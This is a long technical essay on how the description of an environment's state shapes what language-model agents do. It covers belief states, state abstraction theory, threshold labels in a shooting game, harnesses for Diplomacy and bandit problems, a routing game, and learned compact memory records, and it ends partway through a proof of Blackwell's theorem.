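# How the description of a world state shapes what an AI agent does

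## What it means to describe a world state to an agent

An AI agent is a system that chooses an action, receives some information about the result, and chooses again until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Many current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model takes in text, and sometimes images, and outputs text. It has no direct access to a game, a website or a warehouse, so someone has to decide how to describe the current state of that environment. A designer may send a table of numbers, a paragraph of summary, a screenshot, or a few labels such as "health: LOW".

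How a designer describes the world state affects what the agent does, and there are three main views on how to describe it. Some designers want a short description fitted to the task. Some want to pass on the environment's own records unchanged. Others hold that no description is neutral, so a designer can only choose which slant to give it.

### States, observations and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The world state is everything about the environment at a given moment that could affect what happens next. In a shooting game, it includes each player's position and remaining health, and the time left on the clock. An action is a move available to the agent. After each action, the world enters a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An observation is whatever information about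 the state reaches the agent. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each possible action a probability.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to language-model agents and sorts environments by how much of the state the agent can observe. Under full observation, the observation is the state. The paper's examples include GVGAI-LLM, a set of games that gives the model the rules and the current status as text at every step. Under partial observation, the agent gets an incomplete or noisy view. In WebArena, a set of working mock websites, the agent sees only the open tab or the part of a page that fits in the window, and has to infer the rest.

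Let *s*ₜ be the world state at step *t*, *a*ₜ the action, *r*ₜ the reward and *o*ₜ the observation. With full observation, *o*ₜ = *s*ₜ and a policy π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) can ignore the past. With partial observation, the agent needs its history, *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *r*₀, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), and the policy becomes π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ).

In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) use the example of a robot finding its way around an office building to explain why the history matters. If the robot remembers nothing, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. They then work through a small example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start on any of those three. It can move east or west. A move works nine times in ten and otherwise goes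 the opposite way, and a move past either end of the row leaves the robot where it is.

If the robot moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot's view has not changed, but it now has good reason to turn round and go west.

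Kaelbling and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state. A correctly computed belief state is sufficient, meaning that the robot can act as well with it as with the full history. The robot can therefore discard the history and keep only the four numbers. A short description can guide the robot as well as a long one, provided someone knows how to compute it.

### What the model gets on each call

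A language model is stateless, so it keeps no belief state from one call to the next. The surrounding software, called the harness, therefore has to supply the past each time. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines a harness as a program that runs an agent's loop. The harness turns the environment into a prompt, sends it to the model, reads an action from the reply, carries out the action and starts again.

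In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a minimal programming agent called Ark, whose loop takes 18 lines of code. Each request to the model contains fixed instructions, the user's task, any notes on the project, an automatic summary (which files the agent has read, what it has searched for and whether it has run the tests) and the four most recent steps in full. If the agent opened a file six steps ago, the summary still lists the file as read, but the request no longer includes its text.

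Other harnesses keep far more. Commercial coding assistants resend the complete message history on every call, according to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026). Mason examined 857 working sessions and classed 21.8% of the input as waste, mostly definitions of tools the model never used and old results it no longer needed. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) instead replaces the history with a small record that a program updates after each step. In BabyAI, a simulated grid where the agent has to reach a named object, the record holds the agent's position, its heading and where it last saw the target. The full history grows by 48.5 tokens a step, up to 27,500 tokens per call, while the compact record cuts the average input by 95%.

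All of these harnesses add a step to the textbook picture. The harness computes a state description *d*ₜ = φ(*h*ₜ) from the history, and the model then draws its action from π(*a*ₜ | *d*ₜ). If φ gives two different histories the same description, the model's probabilities for every action are the same in both. The forgetful robot had the same problem, but here the designer's choice of φ causes it. The model may also see only a small part of the state when the harness observes all of it, as when a harness reads every variable in a game and passes on six.

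The literature tends to blur the distinction between a world state and its description by calling both a "state". For instance, *Represented but Not Used* (2026) uses "decision state" to mean the current observation plus the interaction history. This is a description, and it may leave out most of what is true in the environment.

### A shooting game in labels

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) describes a real interface of this kind. In its arena game, two teams of two fight over a zone. The first team to hold the zone for a total of eight seconds wins, and a team loses half its progress when one of its players dies. About twice a second, the language model Gemma 3 27B picks one of four skills for each of its two players: Navigate (go to the zone), Combat, Secure (defend the zone from inside) or Retreat (run for a health pickup). Small neural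 networks, trained separately by reinforcement learning, handle the running and shooting.

The networks and Gemma get very different descriptions of the same arena. Each network receives 20 numbers, including angles to the goal and the enemy and seven distance readings from the space ahead. Gemma receives a fixed text with the rules and advice on when to use each skill, followed by a short list of current facts. In the sample prompt that Hösch and colleagues print, the main entries for the second player and for the team are these:

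| Field | Entry in the prompt | Rule behind the label |
|---|---|---|
| Health | MEDIUM (53%) | HIGH above 66%, MEDIUM above 33%, otherwise LOW |
| Distance to goal | NEAR (0.01) | NEAR below 0.15, MID below 0.30, otherwise FAR |
| Distance to visible enemy | NEAR | as for the goal |
| Distance to health pickup | NEAR | as for the goal |
| Distance to teammate | NEAR | as for the goal |
| Time remaining | PLENTY (80%) | PLENTY above 66%, LIMITED above 33%, otherwise URGENT |
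| Goal progress | 60% | no label |

Each label is an abstraction that maps many states to one description. This can hide large differences. Players with 65% and 35% health are both MEDIUM, though the first can take nearly twice as much damage. It can also exaggerate small differences, since 66% health is MEDIUM and 67% is HIGH. The prompt doesn't include the rules for assigning labels, so Gemma has no information about where this cutoff is.

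Using labels loses less information about health than the paper's main text suggests. The main text describes labels "rather than continuous values", but the sample prompt prints the health percentage next to the label, so a model that attends to the figure can still tell 65 from 35. Distances to enemies, pickups and teammates are given only as labels, which hide larger differences. Enemies at 0.16 and 0.29 are both MID, and FAR covers most of the scale, from 0.30 to 1. Gemma does not receive the angles at all.

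Hösch and colleagues say the labels are meant to let the model reason about tactics in terms of meaning. This is plausible because Gemma is frozen, meaning its parameters do not change while it acts. The small networks had ten million training steps per skill to learn how a distance of 0.15 matters in the game. Gemma had no such practice and can rely only on what "near" and "low" meant in the text it learned from. However, the labels do not quite match the advice on skills, which reserves Retreat for "critical health". No label says CRITICAL, so the model has to guess that the designer meant LOW.

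Hösch and colleagues never ran the game with plain numbers in place of the labels, so it is unknown whether the labels helped. They list the lack of systematic prompt tests among their limitations. Over 1,000 matches, the system won 46.4% against 51.5% for a hand-written rule system, a gap that was not statistically significant. Gemma mostly chose Retreat at low health, but the label, the percentage beside it and the written advice all favor retreating, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

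### A board game with facts added

By contrast, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness for the board game Diplomacy that does some of the model's analysis in advance. In the game, seven players, each running a European power, negotiate and then issue orders to their armies and fleets. A player wins by controlling 18 supply centres. The game engine tracks where every unit stands, but a list of positions alone would leave the model much to work out. So for each unit, the harness computes the nearest foreign units, the nearest supply centres that the player does not yet hold, and a route to each, taking into account that armies cannot cross water. It also lists the legal orders. With this help, a model of 24 billion parameters could reliably finish whole games without special training.

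A patient player could derive all of these additions from the positions and a map. The added facts do have to be right, though, and the printed example for an Italian army in Venice is slightly wrong. It gives a three-move route to Vienna by way of Tyrolia and Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna on the standard board, and it lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, which it is not. Someone may have mocked up the example for the figure. Still, it shows that every computed fact adds a risk that raw positions do not have, because it is one more place where a description can lose fidelity (accuracy about the true state).

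### Information, organisation and wording

The two harnesses differ in more than length. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) offer a distinction that helps describe how. They call two representations informationally equivalent if each could be constructed from the other, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A table of coordinates and a plotted curve can hold the same points, but a reader can see the curve's peak at a glance and has to search for it in the table. How easy an inference is also depends on the reader. A chess expert recognizes an open file where a beginner sees only empty squares, and a layout that suits a person may likewise not suit a language model.

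For an agent's state description this gives two things that can change, and ordinary language adds a third:

- Information: which facts about the world state a reader could still recover from the description. Replacing an enemy distance of 0.22 with MID removes some.
- Organisation: how the surviving facts are arranged, and how much work a reader must do to use them. The Diplomacy routes change this.
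- Wording: what the chosen words suggest beyond the facts they report. "LOW" sounds like a problem in a way that "30%" does not. A change in choice that comes from wording alone is a framing effect.

Duffy and colleagues have results on both the information in a description and its organisation. They replayed single moments of a game many times with different prompts, using the small model Devstral-Small. Removing information, in this case the record of earlier orders, raised the share of orders that succeeded. They had noticed that models were swayed by their own orders from previous rounds. Adding a short list of possible moves after a long section that already contained them also raised the success rate. The list added no new facts, so the gain must have come from organisation, or perhaps from repetition.

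Their evidence on wording is dramatic but mixed. Three increasingly aggressive rewrites of the instructions cut the share of "hold" orders by another model, Mistral-Small, from 58.9% to 24.1%. The last rewrite also added worked examples and a demand for a target number of captures, so tone was not the only thing that changed. Because the rewrites changed instructions about how to play, they show that the surrounding text can greatly change a model's play, but they give less evidence about what happens when only the tone of the board description changes.

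The three are hard to separate. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tried to do so in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, using a repeated game in which agents choose routes through a congested network. They varied whose past actions the prompt included, whether it reported payoffs or regret (how much better the best choice would have done), and whether it gave the past as a full transcript or a running summary, and they tested all eight combinations. Play came closer to the game's equilibrium, where no agent gains by switching routes alone, when the prompt used summaries, reported regret or included less about other players. Both the content and its presentation therefore mattered. But the transcript included the agent's own earlier replies and the summary did not, so switching between them changed both information and organisation.

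*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) has a cleaner design, though for the related task of predicting reward. It starts with the environment's raw output, then filters out irrelevant detail while keeping the same unstructured prose, and only then adds structure, so any gain from filtering can be measured separately.

The Electronic Arts labels would need a similar test, because a bare label changes all three things at once. It removes the number, saves the reader from comparing it with a threshold, and adds a word with its own tone. One could run the same matches with "53%", "MEDIUM (53%)" and "MEDIUM". Comparing the first two prompts would show the effect of adding the label, and comparing the last two would show the effect of removing the number. A further run with a neutral code such as "band 2" in place of "MEDIUM" would begin to show how much of the label's effect comes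 from the word.

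## The case for short descriptions fitted to the task

Most facts about a world state don't affect the next decision. A player choosing between fighting and running needs to know about health and nearby enemies, but can ignore the color of the walls. If two states call for the same action, a designer can give them the same description and the agent can still choose correctly in both. Designers who favor short descriptions start from this observation, and can cite a mathematical theory of when it is safe to drop information, as well as experiments in which language models did as well with a short record as with the full history, or better.

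### What a description has to preserve

The theory uses the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that fully observes its state. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of reaching state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*, and a reward *R*(*s*, *a*). It also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The action value *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on.

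An abstraction φ gives many states the same description. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts abstractions into five types by what states must have in common before φ may merge them. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists the types and what happens when an agent uses only the descriptions to plan or to learn by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values by trial and error.

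| States may share a description if they have the same… | Does planning find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning find one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under the optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| Best action | Not always | Not always |

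Each condition is looser than the one above it, so it allows shorter descriptions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) writes the strictest condition as two equations. States *s*₁ and *s*₂ may share a description if, for every action *a* and every group *G* of merged states,

*R*(*s*₁, *a*) = *R*(*s*₂, *a*) and Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*₁, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*₂, *a*), where both sums run over the states *s*′ in *G*.

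In words, every action earns the same reward from both states and has the same chance of leading to each group.

Health labels rarely pass this test. A player with 90 health can survive more hits than one with 80, so the two players' prospects differ even if both should fight. A label such as HIGH can usually preserve only the best action, and that type is the only one in the table that can go wrong.

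Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world, in which each state also has a color and a counter, to show that what a description must include depends on what it has to preserve. A description that preserves the optimal action values needs the color and both coordinates. One that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the coordinates, and one that preserves only the best action needs just the horizontal coordinate. An agent that already has the right rule can act perfectly using the horizontal coordinate alone. An agent that has to work out the rule by planning from that coordinate alone ends up with a worse rule, because a planner has to give all merged states a single value. Two corridors may both call for "go right" although walking down one carries a much larger penalty, and a planner that treats them as the same place can't favor the one with the smaller penalty.

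What a language-model agent needs from a description depends on whether the prompt already tells it how to choose its actions. In the shooting game, the prompt told Gemma when to use each skill, so a label that kept the information needed to choose the best action could be enough. A model that has to plan several moves ahead needs a description that also preserves how good the different states are.

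This view also becomes awkward at its limit, because the shortest description that preserves the best action is the name of that action. A harness that could print "fight" or "retreat" correctly every time would not need a language model. Short descriptions are most useful when a designer can tell which facts matter without already knowing the best action.

### How much a rough description can cost

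Two states are seldom exactly alike, and checking whether they are can mean solving the whole problem first. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore let φ merge states that are nearly alike. In their main case, two states may share a description only if their optimal action values differ by at most a small number ε for every action:

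|*Q*\*(*s*₁, *a*) − *Q*\*(*s*₂, *a*)| ≤ ε

They treat each description as a single state, find the best policy for this simplified problem, and use that policy in the original one. For every state *s*, they prove that

*V*\*(*s*) − *V*ᵠ(*s*) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent expects starting from *s*, and *V*ᵠ(*s*) is what an agent expects if it follows the policy from the simplified problem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

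In the proof, merging shifts an action value by at most ε/(1 − γ), because small errors build up over the discounted future. The agent may overrate one action by that much and underrate another by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent may make such a choice at every step, so the bound has a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 10. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 2. If ε is 0.05, the bound is 10, so it guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99, which suits tasks of about a hundred steps, the bound already reaches the highest possible total at ε = 0.005. If ε is zero, the loss is zero, which formalizes the claim that a well-fitted description loses nothing.

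Abel and colleagues also prove bounds for three other measures of similarity between states. When φ merges states with similar rewards and transitions, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² becomes (1 + γ(|*S*| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |*S*| is the number of states. This bound is much weaker in a large world, since tiny differences in many transition probabilities can add up. The other two measures compare states by how strongly their action values favor each action, and the resulting bounds grow with the number of actions. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one advantage of the approximate approach is that a designer can adjust ε to trade accuracy for brevity.

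These are worst-case guarantees, so the real loss may be far smaller. They also assume that the agent solves the simplified problem perfectly, but a frozen model may choose badly even when the description has lost nothing.

### Where to divide a health bar

For example, suppose a player's health is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the right action is to fight at 50 or above and retreat below 50. Replacing the number with two labels, HIGH for 50 or above and LOW for below 50, loses nothing, because an agent that fights on HIGH and retreats on LOW is always right.

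If the scale is divided at 33 and 66 instead, as in the shooting game, the agent should always retreat on LOW, which covers 33 points, and always fight on HIGH, which covers 34. MEDIUM covers 17 points where retreating is right and 16 where fighting is right. The agent can't tell these apart, so its best policy is to retreat on MEDIUM. It is then right 33 + 34 + 17 = 84% of the time. Three labels do worse than two because neither boundary is at 50.

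Even many labels can lose to two. Nine labels of equal width put 50 in the middle of the fifth label, which runs from 44.4 to 55.6, and the best possible agent is right 94.4% of the time. (The shooting game avoids this loss for health, because its prompt also gives the percentage.)

The share of correct choices can overstate the damage, because the mistakes all fall near 50, where the options probably differ little in value. If the benefit of choosing correctly is proportional to how far health is from 50, the agent with three labels loses only about 5% of the value at stake, even though it chooses wrongly 16% of the time. This is why Abel and colleagues limit how much merged states may differ in value instead of counting mistakes.

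The calculation also holds only if the right threshold stays the same. Suppose a teammate is nearby half the time, the prompt reports this, and fighting is then right at 30 or above. With the two labels divided at 50, the agent can now choose correctly 80% of the time when a teammate is near and 100% of the time otherwise, or 90% overall. With the three labels, the figures are 97% and 84%, or 90.5% overall, which is slightly better. Labels divided at 30 and 50 would allow 100% in both cases. A designer has to know every threshold that matters in a task to fit labels to it perfectly.

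### Summaries in bandit problems

The theory so far shows that a short description need not do harm, but it doesn't explain why an agent would do better with one, since an ideal reasoner could always work out the short description from the long one. Early evidence that language models do benefit came from multi-armed bandits, the simplest problems in which an agent has to learn by trial and error. The agent repeatedly chooses among several buttons, each of which gives a reward with its own unknown probability. It has to divide its presses between exploring and choosing the button that looks best.

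Bandit problems make a clean test because the right summary is known from theory. The number of presses and the average reward for each button are sufficient, since the order of past presses carries no useful information. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses a typical summary, with one line per button giving both figures.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a hard case with five buttons, where the best one paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. They varied several features of the prompt, including whether it listed all past rounds or summarized them, whether it hinted that the model should explore, and whether it asked for step-by-step reasoning. In more than 60% of 500-round runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 settled on a worse button early and never tried the best one again.

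The only combination that worked reliably was GPT-4 with the summary, the hint and a repeated request to reason step by step. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then replaced the summary with the raw list and changed nothing else. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds, the share in which GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half rose from 3% to 12%.

This is decent evidence for summaries, but the agent with the raw list had the higher median reward over those 200 rounds (0.65 against 0.54 on a rescaled measure). Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that reward is too noisy at this scale, and that an agent that has stopped choosing the best button will earn less in the long run. That is reasonable, but it means the benefit of the summary is partly predicted rather than measured.

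The summary also did not help by itself. Without the hint or the reasoning, GPT-4 gave up on the best button in six runs out of ten with the summary and five out of ten with the raw list. It chose the button with the highest average so far 99% of the time with the summary, against 52% with the raw list. A table of averages may encourage a model to pick the largest number.

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, define what it means for such a text description to be sufficient. Let *T* be the number of rounds, and let REG(φ) and REG(raw) be the lowest total regret (reward missed by not choosing the best action) that any policy can achieve with description φ and with the raw history. The description is sufficient if

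[REG(φ) − REG(raw)] / *T* → 0 as *T* → ∞

So the best agent with the summary does as well, on average and in the long run, as the best agent with all the information. By this definition, the raw list and the summary are both sufficient for a bandit. Any difference in how GPT-4 plays with each must therefore come from how the information is organised, which affects how easily GPT-4 can use it.

Nie and colleagues also gave the model more than a summary. For each button, the harness computed the average reward and a bonus for uncertainty, α√(log *t* / *N*), where *t* is the current round, *N* is the number of times the agent has pressed that button, and α sets how much to explore. UCB, a classical bandit algorithm, adds the two numbers and picks the button with the highest total. The model did better with these numbers than with the raw history, but it had little left to do except add and compare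 them, so the harness came close to supplying the answer.

Later work mostly agrees that preparing the history helps, though newer models need less help. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) describes models that fail on the unprocessed problem but manage it when given brief summary statistics. It also finds that reasoning models do better than others. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models the average reward for each of three options. When the options had meaningless names and fixed rewards, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as UCB. But Qwen did much worse when the names were misleading, so wording can affect the choice even when the summary is sufficient. Models also still don't always explore. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents choosing a peer to delegate to often committed to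 one early and stuck with it.

Past data can also affect an agent's behavior just by being in the prompt. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that an agent explored more widely when the list of tested candidates was removed from its prompt, even though it kept a statistical tool that had learned from the same data. Whether this helped varied a lot between datasets, as one would expect if some reward staying close to known results and others reward looking further away.

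In bandit problems, a designer knows what to put in the summary, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that summarizing gets much harder when the right choice depends on changing circumstances. If an agent has tried each action only once or twice in each situation, a table of averages is nearly as long as the history.

### Eight descriptions of a traffic game

The routing experiment by Goodyear and colleagues involves many agents instead of one. In Game A, 18 drivers choose between an upper and a lower route. Each route costs 210 plus 10 for every driver on it. At equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone pays 300. Game B adds a free bridge that lets a driver avoid both fixed charges of 210. The bridge is the cheapest choice for each driver whatever the others do, so at equilibrium all 18 take it and each pays 360 instead of 300. This is an example of Braess's paradox, in which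 adding a road makes traffic worse.

Goodyear and colleagues had 18 GPT-4o agents play each game for 40 rounds under each of the eight descriptions. The table shows the average number of drivers on the upper route in Game A and on the bridge in Game B, with the reported spread in brackets.

| Reported for each past round | Game A, transcript | Game A, summary | Game B, transcript | Game B, summary |
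|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff and everyone's routes | 9.03 (7.26) | 8.90 (3.52) | 4.74 (2.53) | 10.88 (2.46) |
| Payoff and own route | 8.97 (7.24) | 9.35 (2.27) | 8.25 (3.44) | 15.90 (2.77) |
| Regret and everyone's routes | 8.98 (6.71) | 8.75 (2.94) | 9.90 (1.48) | 17.36 (1.93) |
| Regret and own route | 8.79 (7.99) | 7.86 (2.11) | 17.52 (0.66) | 17.71 (1.26) |
| Equilibrium | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 |

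In Game A the averages are all fairly close to nine, but agents with transcripts behaved very differently from agents with summaries. Agents with transcripts tended to crowd onto the same road. In one sample prompt, 17 of the 18 drivers had just chosen the same one. On average, only about 15% of agents with transcripts were on the less crowded route, compared with about 40% of agents with summaries and 50% at equilibrium.

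The "summary" lists every past round, with the agent's choice and whatever route counts, payoffs or regrets that version reports, and omits only the agent's earlier replies. Goodyear and colleagues noticed that agents given the transcript often reasoned from the last round alone, which would explain the stampedes. The result therefore supports dropping an agent's old reasoning, but it doesn't prove that agents do better with less data about the game, or show whether some of the rounds could be dropped too.

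In Game A, the payoff description that covers everyone's routes and the one that covers only the agent's own route contain the same information. Drivers start each round with 400 points, so a driver whose route has *n* drivers in total earns 190 − 10*n*. An agent that knows its own payoff can work out *n*, and then the number on the other route, 18 − *n*. Even so, the spread under the summary fell from 3.52 to 2.27 when the prompt left out the counts, which looks like an effect of how the information was organised.

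In Game A, regret is zero whenever nine or fewer drivers share the agent's route, so it reveals less than the payoff. In Game B, the bridge is always the best choice and so has zero regret in every round. A record that shows zero regret each time the agent took the bridge nearly identifies the best action. Nearly all agents that saw regret and only their own route learned to take the bridge, even when they had the full transcript.

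Finding the bridge left the drivers worse off. At the Game B equilibrium each driver keeps 40 of the 400 points, while an even split between the two old routes would leave each with 100. Goodyear and colleagues report that summaries raised payoffs in Game A and generally lowered them in Game B. A description that fits each agent's next choice well can still be a poor fit for what the group would want.

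Anyone using such agents to imitate people would also choose a different description. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same games, an average of 14.82 people out of 18 took the bridge. Agents given the summary with payoffs and their own route came closest to this, at 15.90. The descriptions that brought play nearest to equilibrium made the agents more consistent than people are.

### Searching for what to keep

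In the bandit and traffic studies, researchers decided what each description contained. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu and colleagues instead let a search procedure write the program φ that updates the agent's compact record *m*ₜ:

*m*ₜ = φ(*m*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁)

The model sees only this record and the task.

Chittepu and colleagues treat a record as sufficient if the same model succeeds nearly as often with it as with the full history (at least 90% as often, in their search). Unlike the abstractions in the classical theory, the record does not have to preserve the best action, because many tasks can be solved in several ways. The standard also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna, which they used, solved only 44% of the classification tasks with the full history, so a record that led to equally poor results would count as sufficient.

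The search begins with a simple program that collects the history. GPT-5.6 Luna then changes an existing program or combines two of them, and the agent plays training tasks with the result. If the agent fails too often, the model compares the failed attempts with full-history attempts, identifies what information was missing and revises the program, up to three times. Among the programs that meet the success requirement, the search favors those that produce shorter records. The search used 5,948 practice episodes across the ten types of task, and the model's first program met the requirements for only two of them.

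Six types of task came from ALFWorld, a text-based household in which the agent finds, cleans, heats or moves objects. The other four came from ScienceWorld, which has simple experiments. Chittepu and colleagues tested the finished programs on 254 tasks that the search had not used. For comparison, they tested a simple alternative that kept only the most recent steps, using about as much text as the learned record. Success rates in the table are averages over three runs.

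| Task | Full history | Learned record | Recent steps only | Change in input length with learned record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 99.3% | 95.7% | 70.2% | −71% |
| Look in Light | 98.2% | 100% | 94.7% | −17% |
| Clean & Place | 69.6% | 73.2% | 70.3% | −53% |
| Heat & Place | 77.8% | 85.2% | 60.5% | −69% |
| Cool & Place | 74.5% | 72.5% | 60.8% | −70% |
| Two Objects | 92.0% | 88.5% | 90.8% | −7% |
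| Lifespan | 86.1% | 91.7% | 88.9% | −48% |
| Forces | 63.9% | 69.4% | 69.4% | +5% |
| Classification | 43.8% | 45.8% | 41.7% | −57% |
| Genetics | 69.4% | 86.1% | 86.1% | −38% |

Across all tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the learned record and 80.2% with the full history, a difference well within the margin of error. With only the recent steps, it succeeded 71.9% of the time. This is strong support for fitted descriptions in particular, because the recent steps were about as short as the learned record but led to clearly worse results. Chittepu and colleagues also tried two methods in which a language model writes summaries during the task. The one with fixed instructions did worse than the learned records on all six types of household task. The other, ACON, first improves its instructions through practice. It did better than the learned records on Pick & Place and Cool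 & Place, and worse on the other four types. The science results are less certain because each type had only 12 to 16 test tasks.

People can read the programs to see what information they keep. For Pick & Place, the program records the agent's location, the target and its destination, what the agent is holding, which places it has searched and which remain, and whether it is searching or ready to pick something up. Once the agent sees the target, the program deletes the list of places left to search. The lifespan program tracks each animal's or plant's stage of development and whether the agent has inspected it at that stage.

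To find out which entries mattered, Chittepu and colleagues hid one kind at a time from the model while the program kept updating the full record. Hiding progress through the task cut success by 36.1 percentage points, hiding recent observations cut it by 29.3, and hiding where the agent had already looked cut it by 29.1. Hiding knowledge of objects and containers lowered success by 15.5 points, and hiding the current location lowered it by only 5.2. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference, but the prompt stated the goal elsewhere.

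The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to which information it needed. On the household tasks, entries about progress made up 2.4% of its references to the record, but hiding them hurt performance most. In Clean & Place, hiding the note that an object was already clean cut success from 73% to 4%. The agent found the object, picked it up and kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps. A designer who shortened a description by cutting what the agent rarely mentions could easily remove information it needs.

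The search barely compressed the history for two types of task, Two Objects and Forces. For both, the best program it found was a few lines of code that kept the last 40 steps. A Forces episode lasts at most 40 steps, so there the record contained the same history as the full prompt. The full-history agent's success rate on Forces ranged from 42% to 92% over the three runs, so the first run's result, 75% with the record and 42% with the full history, is weak evidence of a gain. The experiment can't show whether these tasks need a detailed history or the search missed a shorter record.

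A record that is sufficient for one model might not be sufficient for another. Chittepu and colleagues gave the household programs unchanged to Qwen-3.5-397B and found no significant overall loss compared with giving that model the full history. However, its success rate on Look in Light fell from 95% to 84%. They recommend repeating the search for each new model.

A search like this also depends on having many similar tasks to practice on. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), an agent looks for good reward functions by proposing candidates and studying the results, so it has less basis for deciding in advance which results will matter. Nearly every restriction on its access to past results made the search worse. Removing the observations did harm on every task, and more than removing the agent's own running notes. Showing it only the observations selected by a retrieval rule usually did less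 harm, but still made the search worse.

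## The case for giving the agent the raw state

To fit a description to a task, a designer must know what the task needs, and can be wrong about this in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven games on the Atari 2600, an early games console, from the images on the screen. To save computing time, they gave the network only every fourth frame. This worked in six of the games, but in Space Invaders the lasers blink, and they were invisible in the frames the network received. The researchers used every third frame for that game instead.

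Skipping frames, which seemed a harmless way to save computation, hid the lasers by accident because of how fast they blink in that one game. Designers who favor the raw state expect mistakes like this whenever someone shortens a description. They argue that a designer can't list in advance every detail that will matter, and that an agent can't recover a dropped detail by thinking harder, so it is safer to pass on the environment's own records and let the agent work out what to use. The learned records described earlier avoid some of the guesswork, but finding them took nearly 6,000 practice episodes, and many tasks offer no practice.

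### Processing cannot add information

Two theorems make this argument precise. The data processing inequality concerns amounts of information. Let *S* be the world state, *Y* the raw record that reaches the harness, and *D* the description that the harness computes from *Y*. The mutual information *I*(*S*; *D*) measures how much learning *D* reduces uncertainty about *S*, on average. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the harness uses only *Y*, and perhaps some random numbers, to produce *D*, then

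*I*(*S*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *Y*)

The proof adds up the information in *Y* and *D* together in two ways:

*I*(*S*; *Y*, *D*) = *I*(*S*; *Y*) + *I*(*S*; *D* | *Y*) = *I*(*S*; *D*) + *I*(*S*; *Y* | *D*)

The description was made from the raw record alone, so it adds nothing about *S* once you have the record, and *I*(*S*; *D* | *Y*) is zero. The term *I*(*S*; *Y* | *D*) is what the record adds once you have the description, and it can't be negative. So *I*(*S*; *Y*) is at least as large as *I*(*S*; *D*), and the difference is the information about *S* that the description dropped.

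The inequality holds for every summary, but it doesn't distinguish bits that help the agent decide from bits that don't. In the health-bar example, three labels give an agent 1.58 bits about a player's health, and two labels give it only 1. But the three labels give 0.67 bits about whether to fight, while the two labels give the full 1 bit because they divide at the health level where the decision changes.

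*D* is a garbling of *Y* if someone could produce *D* from *Y* alone, using a fixed rule that may include random noise. In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell proved that *D* is a garbling of *Y* exactly when an agent that maximizes its expected reward can do at least as well with *Y* as with *D* in every possible task.

One direction of the proof is simple. An agent with *Y* can apply the rule to produce *D*, then do whatever it would have done with *D*. If *Y* allows something better, the agent can do that instead.

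For the other direction, suppose *D* is not a garbling of *Y*, and consider tasks in which the agent's only action is to report a value of *D*. An agent that sees *D* can report it perfectly, but no rule based on *Y* produces the same pattern of reports, since such a rule would make *D* a garbling of *Y*. The patterns that rules based on *Y* can produce form a convex set, because the agent can toss a coin to choose between two rules. A flat surface (a hyperplane) therefore separates that set from the perfect pattern, and its coefficients give the rewards for a task in which the agent does better with *D* than with *Y*.

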